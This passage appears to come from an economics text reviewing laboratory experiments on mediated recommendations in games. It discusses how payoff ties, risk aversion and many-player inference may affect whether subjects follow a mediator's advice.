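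The experiments do not show how much a tie between obeying and disobeying affects compliance. Compliance was higher in Cason and Sharma's experiment, where one recommendation gave players the same average earnings either way, than with the good recommendations of Duffy and Feltovich, which gave players a strict incentive to obey. But the games and payoffs also differed, and the tie was only in average earnings. A player told to give way could obey and get 9 or 39, or disobey and get 3 or 48, with the same odds and the same average. Anyone who dislikes risk would strictly prefer to obey. To isolate the effect of a tie, an experiment would have to keep the payoffs fixed and move the mediator's odds gradually inward from an extreme point.

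Almost all the experiments with a mediator use two players with two actions each. In these games, a player can work out what their recommendation reveals about the other player's by computing a single fraction. With ten players and a list of 21 action profiles, each player would have to work out what the other nine had probably heard and trust all of them to obey. These experiments don't show how often people would do that.
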